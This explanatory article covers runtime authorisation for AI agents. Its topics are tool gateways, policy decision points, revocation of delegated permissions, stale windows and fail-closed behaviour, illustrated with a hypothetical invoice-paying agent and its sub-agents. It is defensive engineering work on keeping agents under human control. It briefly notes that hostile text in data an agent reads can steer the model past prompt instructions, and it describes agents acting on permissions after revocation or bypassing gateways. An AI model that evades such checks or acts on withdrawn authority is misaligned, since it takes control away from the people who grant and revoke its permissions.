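# Revocation propagation and structured refusal codes in runtime AI authorisation systems

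## How a runtime authorisation system grants, withdraws and refuses

A runtime authorisation system is software that decides, while an AI agent is working, whether to allow each action the agent attempts. It checks the action against a permission that somebody has granted the agent, which lasts until it expires or its owner withdraws it. Computer scientists have worked on granting, checking and withdrawing permissions since the days of shared mainframes. Withdrawal is the difficult part because, by then, copies of the permission may sit on several machines, other programs may have received a share of it, and work that relied on it may be half done.

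### Agents, tool calls and gateways

An AI agent is a program that works in a loop with a large language model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into steps. A user or another system gives the agent an instruction. The agent passes it to the model with other context, such as descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model's output selects a tool, the agent invokes it, and the result goes back to the model as new context. This repeats until the model's output or the agent's own logic ends the task. The text is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. An IETF working group has since adopted it under a new name, but it is still a work in progress.

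A tool is any outside service that the agent can invoke, such as a database, a mail server, a bank's payment interface or even a second agent. Each invocation is a tool call. The model only produces text, so it can move money or delete a file only through a tool call, which makes the call the natural place for a check. A tool gateway is software between the agent and its tools that checks the calls, which have to pass through it.

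In a hypothetical company, the finance manager has set up an accounts agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent reaches the payment tools through eight gateways. It has passed part of its right to pay to a sub-agent, which may pay invoices of up to €1,000. Each grant of authority, from manager to agent and from agent to sub-agent, is called a delegation. At 12:00:00 the manager withdraws the accounts agent's right to pay.

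### Why a login check is not enough

Logging in establishes who is calling, but does little to establish whether the four-hundredth invoice that caller tries to pay in a morning should be paid. According to *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a single-author preprint on a control system of the same name, identity systems govern who may act but leave open whether a particular action should run.

The gap was tolerable for human staff, who work at human speed and make a modest number of requests. In *The Agent Access Model*, a reference architecture from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that the arrangement fails with agents, because an agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can read a table and send it elsewhere before a monitor tuned to human behaviour has finished sampling. Silverlock proposes authorising every action separately, with no approval carrying over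 to the next. Each decision takes into account the agent's identity, its authorised task, and the sensitive material the task has already accessed.

A login can never supply that last item. In Silverlock's example, a nightly agent fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to a finance channel. Once the agent has received the protected data, the system closes the routes to the processor and to vendor support but leaves the finance channel open. The agent ends the run with narrower permissions than it started with, although its identity has not changed.

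### One payment through the system

At 11:40 the model's output calls for the payment of invoice 4417, for €820. The agent sends the tool call to one of the eight gateways. The gateway is a policy enforcement point (PEP), the component that lets an action through or blocks it. It holds the call and sends a request to the policy decision point (PDP), the component that evaluates a proposed action and returns permit or deny. The two components are often separate programs, so that eight gateways can share one set of rules.

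Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, set out a common format for this exchange. It is a final specification of the OpenID AuthZEN working group, and so on firmer footing than most documents in this field. A request has a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, a context. For the invoice it could look like this:

```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "accounts-agent" },
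  "action":   { "name": "pay_invoice",
                "properties": { "amount_eur": 820 } },
  "resource": { "type": "invoice", "id": "4417" },
  "context":  { "time": "11:40:00" }
}
```

The answer has one required field, `decision`, which is either true or false. If it is false, the gateway must block the payment. If it is true, the gateway normally lets the payment proceed, but may still reject the call if the answer includes extra information that the gateway cannot interpret. This information can include a reason for the decision, but Gazitt and colleagues leave the form of that reason to each implementer. Refusal codes, which are fixed machine-readable identifiers of why a system denied an action, therefore need separate treatment.

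If the answer is true, the gateway forwards the call to the payment tool. The forwarded call must be identical to the one that was checked, because otherwise the agent could change the amount or the recipient after the decision and make a payment that was never checked. Silverlock therefore has the gateway freeze the whole request, including its arguments, before requesting a decision. Fatmi gets the same result with a signed approval that contains a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the exact action. The component that carries out the approval executes only an action that matches the hash.

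A gateway is also useless if the agent can bypass it. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. But the preprint also reports a "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by its own definition means about seven executions without a valid approval in every 10,000 attempts. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests. That may be right, but it is in tension with the finding that no direct call succeeded.

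The last part of the system is the log. Kasselman and colleagues require it to record at least the agent's identity, the user it acts for, the tool, the action and decision, the time, an identifier that links related events, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any revocation with its cause. Fatmi's records add the version of the policy in force and a hash of the previous record, so that a later change to an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. With such a log, the finance manager can at least check afterwards which payments went through after 12:00:00 and under which version of the policy.

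On one workstation, Fatmi measured the time taken to put an action into standard form, evaluate the policy and record the result. The median was 2.24 milliseconds and the 95th percentile was 9.61 milliseconds. These figures exclude network delay, which may well be the larger part of the total for eight gateways in different places. Network delay is also the reason for the design choice that causes most of the problems with revocation.

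### A record to look up, or a token to check

A permission can be a record in a central store, which a gateway checks whenever the agent tries to act. It can also be a token that the agent presents to the gateway. The token lists what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and it includes the issuer's digital signature. A gateway with the issuer's public key can verify by itself that the issuer signed the token and that nobody has altered it since.

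The distinction is far older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the two designs list-oriented and ticket-oriented. In a list-oriented system each protected object has a list of those who may use it; in a ticket-oriented one each user holds unforgeable tickets, one per object. (Their glossary uses "propagation" for the passing on of access from one user to another. In recent work on revocation the word usually refers to the spread of a withdrawal from machine to machine.)

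Both designs exist within OAuth 2.0, the widely used standard by which a person lets one piece of software act on their behalf in another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) explains how each design affects revocation. If the token is a handle, meaning a reference to data held by the issuer, the receiving server has to check with the issuer each time a client presents it. The issuer can therefore revoke the token at any time, and the next check will fail. A server that receives a self-contained token does not check with the issuer, so immediate revocation requires an additional channel between the two, which had no standard form in 2013.

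A self-contained token is both fast to check and hard to withdraw because the gateway does not call the issuer. This saves a network round trip on every payment and lets the gateway keep working when the issuer is down, but it also means that the gateway is not notified of changes. Suppose the accounts agent receives a ten-minute token at 11:55:00 and the manager forbids further payments at 12:00:00. The token's signature is still valid, and it does not expire for another five minutes. A gateway that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the token until 12:05:00. At one payment every two seconds, it will let through 150 payments that the manager has already forbidden.

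Putting more detailed rules in a token does not help the server detect a revocation. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft with no working group behind it, puts whole rules into a token's authorisation data. For instance, a rule may let an agent add items to a shopping cart if the amount is at most 50. The receiving server evaluates the rule for each request. This check is local and quite precise about the current request, but it cannot detect that the manager changed their mind at noon, because neither the token nor the request contains that information.

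*On Secure Distributed Implementations of Dynamic Access Control* (2008) shows that once users can lose access while the system is running, a distributed implementation of access control is no longer safe, but that adding a clock makes a safe one possible. A token's expiry time is roughly such a clock. It guarantees that the old permission ends at a known time. The issuer can bring that time forward by issuing shorter-lived tokens, but these must be renewed more often.

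### Revocation, stale windows and refusals

Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission before it expires. The stale window is the time between the revocation and the moment an enforcement point stops honouring the old permission. It is five minutes for the gateway above and may differ for each of the other seven. Lodderstedt and colleagues state that invalidation takes place immediately, but concede that in practice some servers may have received the revocation while others have not. To cover this interval, they rely partly on the client, which must stop using the token once the issuer has confirmed the revocation. That is reasonable when an application asks to revoke its own token, the case they mainly had in mind, but it is weak protection when the client is the agent that the manager wants to stop.

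Kasselman and colleagues also require any component that receives notice of a revocation to stop using cached decisions or tokens that are no longer valid. A gateway that never receives the notice can therefore go on approving payments without breaking the rule.

The information a gateway needs for a decision is sometimes missing or too old, perhaps because the network to the decision point has failed. A gateway fails closed if it then blocks the action, and fails open if it allows it. If the connection drops at 11:30, failing closed leaves legitimate invoices unpaid, but failing open lets an agent with no right to pay invoices pay them if the connection is still down at 12:01. Writers on agent security mostly favour failing closed. Gazitt and colleagues' specification treats an error in an individual evaluation as a denial. Fatmi forced timeouts or triggered a kill switch in 200 test cases,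 and all 200 ended in denial or in a wait for human approval.

From here on, a refusal means a denial by the authorisation system. In a model refusal, the model produces text that declines the request, perhaps because an invoice looks fraudulent. No tool call leaves the agent, so the gateway has nothing to block or record. Model refusals are also less reliable. An instruction in the prompt shapes what a model does, but Silverlock points out that hostile text in the data an agent reads can steer the model into ignoring it. Telling the accounts agent at noon to stop paying invoices would therefore not be a revocation, because the gateways have to refuse the payments whatever the model outputs.

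### What the withdrawal at noon leaves open

Agents make these old problems worse. They call tools quickly, so they can take many actions in even a short stale window, and they delegate further, so one grant becomes several. They also keep working after the person who started them has left, when nobody is there to notice that a permission is gone.

For the company, the manager's decision at 12:00:00 raises these questions:

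1. Which permissions end? The sub-agent drew its right from the accounts agent, but it may hold another from elsewhere. *VERA* (2026), a preprint on agent workflows that cross company boundaries, argues that a revocation must specify its target before anyone chooses a way to send it.
2. How long may a gateway rely on an answer it obtained before noon?
3. How does the revocation reach all eight gateways, including one that is offline at the time?
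4. What becomes of a payment that the agent queued at 11:59:58? *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), also a preprint, treats delegation and such delayed work as a single problem.
5. How can the manager tell that the revocation is complete? The preprint *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) separates the issuer's decision, the acknowledgement of the message, its storage at the gateway, enforcement there, and the prevention of the payment itself. Success at the early stages can hide a gateway that still honours the old permission.
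6. What should the code on a refused payment say?
7. How much of the reason should the agent see, given that an attacker may be steering it?
8. Can an auditor who was not there check that a refusal took place?
9. How much of the proposed machinery has anyone tested outside a laboratory?

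## Which permissions end when one delegation is withdrawn

Before a server can send out the finance manager's noon decision, somebody has to settle its target, the set of permissions that end. The manager may have meant one token, every token the accounts agent holds, everything the agent has passed on to others, or only the link between the manager and that agent. These options have nearly the same effect when there is one manager and one agent, but their effects differ when agents share helpers or work across company boundaries.

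### The limits of revoking one token

OAuth's standard revocation request names a single token, but revoking that token can also end related ones. A client often holds a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. If the client revokes the refresh token, a server that supports access-token revocation should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant. If the client revokes an access token, the server may also revoke the refresh token. Lodderstedt and colleagues let each server set its own policy and see no harm in the differences, because a client must be ready to lose a token at any time. That reasoning is adequate for a phone app, but the manager needs to know whether the sub-agent can still pay invoices, and the reasoning does not settle that.

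The manager could not make this request anyway, because the server accepts it only from the client to which it issued the token. The accounts agent would have to ask for its own token to be revoked. The manager can withdraw the whole grant by some other route, which the standard leaves open. The client cannot tell from the reply whether its request revoked the token, because the server returns the same success code if the token was invalid to begin with, and the client ignores the body of the response.

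### Naming the delegation

*VERA* treats the delegation itself as the target of revocation. Each party can be drawn as a point and each delegation as an arrow from giver to receiver. The arrows never form a loop, because a repeated call counts as a new event. Some points are roots, whose authority everyone accepts from the start; here the only root is the manager. An agent has authority if at least one chain of valid arrows leads to it from a root. The preprint's term for this is disjunctive authority, meaning that when an agent has two sponsors, either is enough.

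Call the graph G, and write reach(G) for every party that a chain from a root reaches. Withdrawing delegation e then ends the authority of exactly these agents:

```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})
```

The backslash means "minus", so the set contains every agent that had authority with e in place and has none without it. An agent loses its authority if and only if every chain leading to it uses e, because one chain that avoids e is enough to keep that authority. A program can find the set by walking the graph twice, once with e and once without. *VERA*'s prototype took between 0.17 and 2.15 milliseconds on generated graphs of 200 to 2,000 agents.

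Each permission needs its own graph. If someone else lets the sub-agent read invoices but not pay them, that delegation is an arrow in the graph for reading, so it cannot preserve the sub-agent's right to pay.

### Cutting off too much or too little

Suppose the company also has a purchasing agent, which has given the same sub-agent the right to pay invoices. Call the manager M, the accounts agent A, the purchasing agent B and the sub-agent C:

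```
M → A → C
M → B → C
```

When the manager withdraws M → A, only A loses its authority, because chains from the manager still reach B and C. A tree cascade would revoke A and every agent below it, including C, even though the purchasing agent still sponsors C. Purchasing's invoices would then go unpaid because of a decision about accounts. This is over-revocation, here by one agent. *VERA*'s own example has a further agent below C, so the cascade wrongly revokes two.

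Now take the purchasing agent away, and let C pass part of its right to a currency agent, D, at an outside payment firm:

```
M → A → C → D
```

Withdrawing M → A should end A, C and D. A cascade confined to the company's own systems ends A and C but misses D, which can keep making payments even though its permission no longer traces back to anyone with authority. Over-revocation causes an outage, but under-revocation like this is a security failure.

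The confined cascade follows from how organisations administer permissions. An OAuth server revokes the tokens it issued itself. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, deleting a role binding affects only one namespace, a separate part of the installation.

The table compares the possible targets on both graphs. It assumes that C and D hold their own tokens, which stay valid until somebody revokes them.

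| What the manager revokes | What ends when C has two sponsors | What ends when D is at another firm |
|---|---|---|
| One of A's tokens | That token; A may hold others | That token; C and D continue wrongly |
| Agent A alone | A | A; C and D continue wrongly |
| A and everything below it | A, and C wrongly | A, C and D |
| A and everything below it inside the company | A, and C wrongly | A and C; D continues wrongly |
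| The delegation M → A | A | A, C and D |

Only the last row is correct on both graphs, but it covers only the withdrawal of M → A. If the manager wanted to stop all invoice payments, withdrawing M → A was the wrong choice, because C can still pay invoices for purchasing.

C must also stop acting on the accounts agent's authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* therefore has the system record which sponsor C currently relies on and requires an explicit switch to the surviving one. Otherwise the retired permission could live on under C's name. (Payments that C has already queued are a separate problem.)

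### Two withdrawals at once

In the graph with two sponsors, suppose accounts and purchasing both withdraw their delegations to the sub-agent, C, at the same moment. One server processes the withdrawal of A → C and removes nobody's authority, because C still has a chain through B. Another server processes the withdrawal of B → C and also removes nobody's authority, because it finds a chain through A. Merging these two empty sets of revocations gives an empty set, so C keeps the right to pay even though it has no sponsor.

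The correct calculation removes both arrows before looking for survivors:

```
T({A→C, B→C}, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {A→C, B→C}) = {C}
```

The mistake comes from computing both answers on the graph as it was before either withdrawal. A single server that deletes A → C before it considers B → C will get the right result. The mistake can therefore happen when servers work in parallel, or when software computes each withdrawal in a batch separately and then merges the answers.

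*VERA* tested 39,991 batches, each of two to four delegations to the same agent, on 200 random graphs. Merging the separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases, and never more than five. That rate depends on how *VERA* built the graphs, but the situation can arise in practice, since a stolen key or the reversal of a bad policy can remove several delegations at once.

A gateway can make a related mistake if it stores too little. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a preprint on what agents must retain about revocable permissions, constructs two graphs that differ by one delegation. In both, a root o delegates to p, q and v, and the only chain to v is the direct one. In the second graph, q also delegates to p. If o withdraws its delegations to v and p, and p then tries to delegate to v, the new delegation is valid only in the second graph, where q still sponsors p. A gateway that had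 stored only the chain to v would have identical records in both cases. To handle later changes, it must also store delegations that do not currently affect v.

### Checking the answer without seeing the whole graph

The payment firm that runs D has reason to check the company's list of agents that lost the permission, but the company has reason not to disclose every internal delegation. *VERA* tries to meet both needs. The organisation behind the delegating agent signs each delegation, and the organisation behind the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations its agent has accepted. After a withdrawal, the company sends the firm a list of the agents that lost the permission and a list of those that kept it, with one intact delegation chain for each agent that kept it. The firm also has a signed roster of every agent that held the permission before the withdrawal.

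The firm then checks three things:

- Every party on the roster is on exactly one of the two lists.
- Each survivor's chain has valid signatures and contains no revoked delegation.
- Every delegation to an ended agent that is still in force comes from another ended agent.

The last check relies on the signed lists of accepted delegations. Without them, a dishonest company could make C look cut off by leaving B → C out of the evidence. In tests, the verifier rejected all 40 attempts at this forgery.

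Checking a proof took a median of 45.9 milliseconds for 200 agents and 463.6 milliseconds for 2,000. This is slower than the graph calculation, but a firm runs the check once for each revocation bundle rather than on every tool call. The proof offers only a modest gain in secrecy because it still contains 65 to 69% of the bytes in the full signed graph. It also does not cover revocations that the firm has not yet received, or an organisation that signs contradictory statements.

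### How much the tests establish

The main test in *VERA* replayed workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for writing agent programs. It ran 25 cells, each a workflow with a particular input, 20 times each, producing 500 traces. In 13 cells at least one agent had several sponsors, and in 8 cells agents from different organisations shared a helper. *VERA* selected 320 withdrawals in which an agent lost one sponsor but still had another. The tree cascade wrongly revoked the shared agent in all 320.

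Across a wider set of 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade found the exact target in 35.7% of cases. The cascade confined to one organisation found it in 49.0%, and it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the target crossed an organisational boundary.

The 20 runs of a cell are deterministic repeats, so the 320 cases presumably include only 16 distinct ones. *VERA*'s own method scores 1,960 out of 1,960, but this is almost guaranteed because its formula defines the right answer. The workflows were also chosen for the study, so 13 out of 25 is a poor guide to how often real companies share agents.

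On larger generated graphs, the tree cascade wrongly ended an average of 5.9 of 100 agents per withdrawal in the mildest setting and 79.7 of 2,000 in the worst, or about 6% and 4%. The generator links each new agent to two or four existing ones, so sharing is probably almost universal from the start. The graphs therefore indicate the damage where sharing is common, but they do not measure how common it is, and the paper presents them only as stress tests.

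The closest thing to field evidence comes from 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. Their code yielded 47 graphs, 31 of which had a point with several incoming arrows. However, an arrow in these graphs means that one step can follow another, which need not involve a grant of authority. Most of the graphs also contained loops, which the formula does not allow. On the 18 without loops, the tree cascade gave the wrong set for 54.9% of arrows. The authors leave production-scale traces to later work.

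### What other designs revoke

Most other proposals revoke permissions by naming an agent. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) responds to the shortcomings of requests that revoke a single token, in particular that a sub-agent's tokens stay valid after the agent above it loses its own. It is an individual Internet-Draft from April, due to expire on 29 October 2026. A revocation request must include the agent's identifier, a reason and a cascade depth, where 0 means this agent only and −1 means everything below it too. Optional fields can suspend the agent for a number of seconds or remove only some of its permissions.

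The reply is more useful than a bare success code. It includes a status, a transaction number, a time, and counts of agents revoked directly, agents revoked by the cascade, tokens revoked and notifications sent. It also lists any failures, gives the status of each affected agent and points to an entry in the audit log. In the draft's example, revoking one agent also revokes three sub-agents and cancels 15 tokens. The finance manager could see at once from such a reply whether the sub-agent was among those revoked.

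But the manager cannot name M → A in the request. If the accounts agent has one sub-agent of its own and shares another with purchasing, a depth of 0 leaves its own sub-agent running, while a depth of −1 also stops the shared one. Chen and Su give no rule for an agent with a second sponsor. They promise batch revocation, but the request can name only one agent, so a batch seems to mean all of that agent's tokens. They also cite agents that work across organisations as a reason for the draft, but do not define how one organisation's server passes a cascade to another's. A server can reject a caller who lacks permission to revoke an agent, but the draft does not settle who has that permission, and its security section is still blank. This omission is serious because a single request could stop all of a company's agents.

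At least one identity platform, described in the preprint *xChk* (2026), reportedly uses a tree cascade in production. When somebody deletes a parent agent, the platform also revokes all its descendants and their access keys. It finds the descendants through a field that records each agent's parent, and that field appears to have no room for a second sponsor.

A system can also rule out sharing. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a preprint on agents that rewrite or copy themselves, allows each new version of an agent only one parent. Cutting off an ancestor ends every version that depends on it, and a descendant can continue only with a fresh grant from an independent root. This makes the tree cascade exact. The finance manager's company could do the same by running a separate payment sub-agent for each department, but it would then have more agents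 to run and watch.

A gateway can also get the right result without computing the set of ended agents. In *AgentCap* (2026), another preprint, a token carries its whole chain of delegations, and the verifier checks every link for revocation each time someone uses the token. A revoked link invalidates only that chain, so C could still present a token that came through purchasing. The drawback is that the verifier must repeat these checks on every call and needs current revocation data.

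*Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, also treats the chain as the unit of revocation. *VERA* criticises an earlier version for giving each agent a single parent. That criticism may be out of date. The September version invalidates every chain that depends on the revoked delegation, so an agent with an independent chain should keep its access through that chain.

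Pidlisnyi also has a rule against authority coming back silently, which the finance manager could need. If the manager restores the accounts agent's right at 14:00, a sub-agent that lost its authority at noon also gets it back under *VERA*'s definition, because nobody ever withdrew A → C. This happens whether or not the manager remembers that the sub-agent exists.

### When one sponsor is not enough

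The analysis above applies only when one surviving chain is enough to preserve a permission. Suppose instead that a payment above €10,000 needs approval from both finance and purchasing. If finance withdraws, the right to make such payments should end, but the formula preserves it because a chain through purchasing survives. *VERA* excludes such policies and notes that they need a different target.

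*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* handles them by listing, for each agent, the smallest sets of root approvals that are enough together. With F for finance, P for purchasing and L for the legal department, the lists look like this:

- Either finance or purchasing: {F}, {P}
- Both finance and purchasing: {F, P}
- Any two of the three departments: {F, P}, {F, L}, {P, L}

The agent loses its permission when every set on its list contains a withdrawn approval. If finance withdraws, {P} remains intact under the first policy and {P, L} under the third, but the permission ends under the second. If purchasing also withdraws, the permission ends under all three. A separate check must confirm that the delegations between the roots and the agent are still valid.

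A plain list of everyone who has approved an agent does not show whether the agent needs all of those approvals or only one. If the system treats every approval as necessary, withdrawing one cuts off agents that still have enough support. If it treats any approval as sufficient, agents can continue without one they need. Listing every sufficient set of approvals avoids both errors, but the lists can get long. For example, a rule requiring approval from any five of ten managers produces 252 sets.

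### When a blunt cascade is the right choice

If a thief copied the accounts agent's signing key some time before noon, the delegation A → C may be genuine or forged, and there may be other forgeries that nobody at the company has seen. Calculating exactly which permissions should end is of little use when the graph may contain forged delegations with valid signatures. *VERA* acknowledges that revoking a whole agent, or a whole organisation, is a better response to a stolen key. The example request in Chen and Su's draft, which gives a security incident as its reason and sets no limit on the cascade, also fits this case well. Under *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft that expired in August 2026, a security tool instead asks the server to revoke all of one user's tokens and demand a new login.

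The two kinds of error also do very different amounts of harm. In the 100-agent generated graphs, a tree cascade wrongly ended about six agents. If restoring each takes ten minutes, the company loses an hour of staff time and whatever work the agents would have done in the meantime. One missed agent that can pay €1,000 every two seconds can send out €30,000 in a minute. If the company cannot tell which delegations are genuine, it should cut off the whole tree and restore the shared agents afterwards.

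Restoring permissions also needs care, because an agent the thief controls could otherwise issue the new ones. *xChk* requires recovery to start from a separately verified root and does not accept permissions reissued by an agent that has lost its own. If the manager has only moved the accounts work to another team, there is no such reason to distrust the delegation graph, and cutting off purchasing's payments would be a mistake.

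## How long a gateway may rely on an old answer

The payments can continue after noon even if the company knows which permissions end then, because the eight gateways still hold answers they obtained earlier. The company can limit the damage without sending the gateways anything by making each answer expire quickly. The issuer or decision point then has to handle many more requests, and legitimate work stops when it goes down.

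### Answers that expire

Five mechanisms work in this way.

| Mechanism | What the gateway holds | When a new check is due | If the check is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | The issuer's public key; the agent brings the token | Before the token expires | The agent's calls fail once the token expires |
| Lease | A promise from the issuer, valid for a fixed term | Before the term ends | The gateway stops relying on the permission when the term ends |
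| Heartbeat-bound credential | A credential and the latest proof that its parent is alive | At every heartbeat | The credential stops working, even if nobody revoked it |
| Token introspection | Nothing, or a saved reply | On every call, or when the saved reply is too old | The company must have chosen between blocking and allowing |
| Cached decision | A permit or deny for one particular request | When the answer is too old or the request differs | The company must have chosen between blocking and allowing |

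A short-lived token requires the least work from the gateway, and the issuer revokes the permission by not renewing the token. The preprint *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours combining short-lived, narrow authority with a stable identity record for each agent. After the permission was withdrawn at noon, the company could set the accounts agent's record to "suspended" and let the last token expire, while keeping the record available to auditors.

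*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) considers expiry times poorly suited to fast agents and proposes limiting the number of operations instead. A token good for 20 payments limits the damage to 20 payments, however quickly the agent makes them. But if each of the eight gateways counts separately, the agent can make 160 payments. Dividing the 20 among the gateways prevents this, but one gateway may then block a legitimate payment while another still has some of its share left.

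With a lease, the issuer lets a gateway rely on a permission for a fixed time, such as 300 seconds, and records which gateway holds the lease. To revoke the permission early, the issuer asks every holder to give up its lease and waits for the leases of any that do not reply to expire. Even a disconnected gateway must stop relying on the permission when its lease expires, so the issuer can calculate when the revocation will take full effect at the latest.

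This guarantee depends on the gateway's clock. A clock that runs 1% slow stretches a 300-second lease to 303 seconds. The gateway should also time the lease from when it sent its request, or a slow reply will lengthen the lease. The multi-machine experiments in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* required all 16 machines to keep their clocks within 10 milliseconds, which is far stricter than a 300-second lease needs.

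Heartbeat-bound credentials, which Saurabh Deochake proposed in 2026, apply the idea to chains of agents. According to Zhu and Wang, the parent agent regularly proves that it is alive, which limits the "zombie window", the time a sub-agent keeps working after its parent has lost its authority, provided that certain assumptions about timing and keys hold. If the accounts agent produces a proof every 10 seconds and the gateways accept proofs up to 30 seconds old, the sub-agent can continue for at most 30 seconds after the last proof.

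A heartbeat proves only that something with the parent's key is still running. A thief who has copied the accounts agent's key can keep producing valid heartbeats, so the gateways also need current proof from the manager's side that the accounts agent still has its authority. Another drawback of the design is that a crash of the accounts agent stops a sub-agent that is working properly.

A gateway that uses token introspection on every call does not rely on old answers. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the gateway sends the token and its own credentials to the issuer over an encrypted connection. The only required field in the reply is `active`, but the issuer may add the token's scope, owner and expiry time.

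The value `false` can mean that the token has expired, that its owner has revoked it, that the issuer has no record of it, or that this gateway is not authorised to query it. Richer advises the issuer not to disclose which, to limit what outsiders learn. The company's staff therefore cannot distinguish a revocation from a misconfigured gateway from the reply alone. The standard also lets the gateway save replies, which reduces the load on the issuer but brings back the stale window.

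A cached decision is narrower than a saved introspection reply. It covers one combination of subject, action, resource and context, so a permit for invoice 4417 does not cover invoice 4418. Since the accounts agent pays each invoice once, caching decisions avoids almost no authorisation checks on payments, though it helps with data the agent reads repeatedly. A gateway should not reuse an answer that depends on a running budget, because every payment changes the budget.

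Denials go stale too. If the manager restores the permission at 14:00, a gateway that keeps denials for ten minutes may block legitimate payments until 14:10.

### The price of a shorter life

Suppose a gateway keeps each answer for T seconds and then fetches a new one. After the manager revokes a permission, the gateway keeps accepting calls under it until the next refresh, which may be anywhere from almost zero to almost T seconds away. If the revocation is equally likely to come at any moment in the cycle, the average delay is T/2 seconds. An agent making r calls a second then gets about rT/2 calls through after the revocation on average, and at most rT.

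If N gateways each hold K permissions and refresh each one separately, the decision point receives NK/T requests a second. The table uses r = 2, N = 1,000 and K = 50.

| T | Average stale calls | Maximum stale calls | Refresh requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s | 300 | 600 | 167 |
| 60 s | 60 | 120 | 833 |
| 10 s | 10 | 20 | 5,000 |
| 1 s | 1 | 2 | 50,000 |

The average number of stale calls multiplied by the refresh load is rNK/2, which is 50,000 in every row. So within this scheme, halving the stale calls always doubles the load.

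The average is a poor basis for planning, because revocations do not come at random moments. Suppose a thief starts using a permission that nobody has used for days. The first call makes the gateway fetch a fresh answer, which it keeps for 300 seconds. A monitor raises the alarm after 20 seconds, and the manager revokes the permission at once. The gateway still relies on its old answer for another 280 seconds, long enough for the thief to make 560 calls at two per second.

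The result is also closer to the maximum when there are several gateways. If the eight gateways refresh at independent times, the average wait until the last of them has a new answer is 8T/9, or 267 seconds when T is 300. An agent that tries another gateway after each refusal can make about 533 calls in that time.

The load is usually lower than NK/T, because a gateway can wait to refresh an answer until a call needs it. If agents use each permission about once a minute at random times, a gateway with a 10-second limit refreshes each answer every 70 seconds on average, because the answer expires after 10 seconds and the next call comes about 60 seconds later. This reduces the load from 5,000 requests a second to about 714.

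Fetching a single list of recent revocations instead of 50 separate answers reduces the load more, to N/T, or 100 requests a second with a 10-second limit. The list must include every permission that has ended, including those of sub-agents. Otherwise, the gateway must use its own copy of the delegations to work out which other permissions have ended.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* compared this kind of polling with other mechanisms in a simulation of 1,000 gateways in which some messages were deliberately suppressed. At a suppression level of 20%, polling a revocation log let through 50.5 stale calls per gateway. Pushing revocations to the gateways, with a separate path to repair missed deliveries, let through 0.9 and used about eight messages per gateway, compared with six for polling. The simulation used simplified models of each mechanism, so the ratio may not carry over to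 real systems, but it suggests that polling alone lets through more stale calls than pushing revocations and repairing missed deliveries.

### Caches that feed other caches

A decision point may itself work from a saved copy of the delegations. Suppose it keeps this copy for 60 seconds, and the gateway keeps the decision point's answers for 30:

- 11:59:59: the decision point makes a new copy of the delegations.
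- 12:00:00: the manager withdraws the accounts agent's right to pay.
- 12:00:58: the gateway requests a new answer and receives a permit, because the decision point's copy is still the old one.
- 12:00:59: the decision point replaces its copy and now has the withdrawal.
- 12:01:28: the gateway's permit expires.

The old permission remained in effect for 88 seconds, although neither component kept anything for more than 60. In general, the maximum stale window is the sum of the lifetimes, here 90 seconds, and the average is half that sum. If the decision point had issued a five-minute token at 12:00:58 instead, the agent could have used it until 12:05:58.

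The lifetimes add up because each component starts counting when it receives its copy. The company can prevent this by attaching the time of the original data to every answer. With a 60-second limit on the age of the data, the gateway's new permit at 12:00:58 would be usable for only one more second, because it is based on data from 11:59:59. A single limit then applies to the whole stack, though its components must refresh more often.

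Delegation raises the same problem, since a sub-agent's token could outlast the permission it came from. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a preprint, describes a proxy that checks agents' calls against digitally signed authorisations. In this design, the validity period of a delegated authorisation must lie within that of the one above it, so no authorisation in a chain can outlast the first. The rule does not help if the issuer renews the first authorisation automatically, so each renewal must check that the manager still grants the permission.

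### When the decision point does not respond

*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, an individual Internet-Draft by Saha (2026), requires each company to choose in advance one of three settings for when a gateway needs a new answer and cannot get one. The draft recommends `fail_closed` and forbids making `fail_open` the default. The middle setting, `fail_static`, allows only actions on a locally saved list. These must be reads or reversible actions, and must not need a budget, human approval or any special condition. The gateway records these actions and delivers the records later.

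Under `fail_static`, the accounts agent could keep reading invoices but could not pay any, because payments draw on a budget. That division is sensible, but the rule sets no maximum age for the saved list. A gateway that has been offline for a week could still let an agent read files that the agent lost access to on the first day.

Saha also distinguishes a failure from a denial. A decision point whose database is down should not return an ordinary denial, because staff could mistake the fault for a policy decision. The gateway should treat the decision point as unreachable and apply the setting above.

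Racioppi's *Mandato* includes a time limit, which `fail_static` lacks. The enforcement point fails closed once its revocation information is older than a configured limit. The preprint gives no value for the limit and no measurements, since the system is still under construction.

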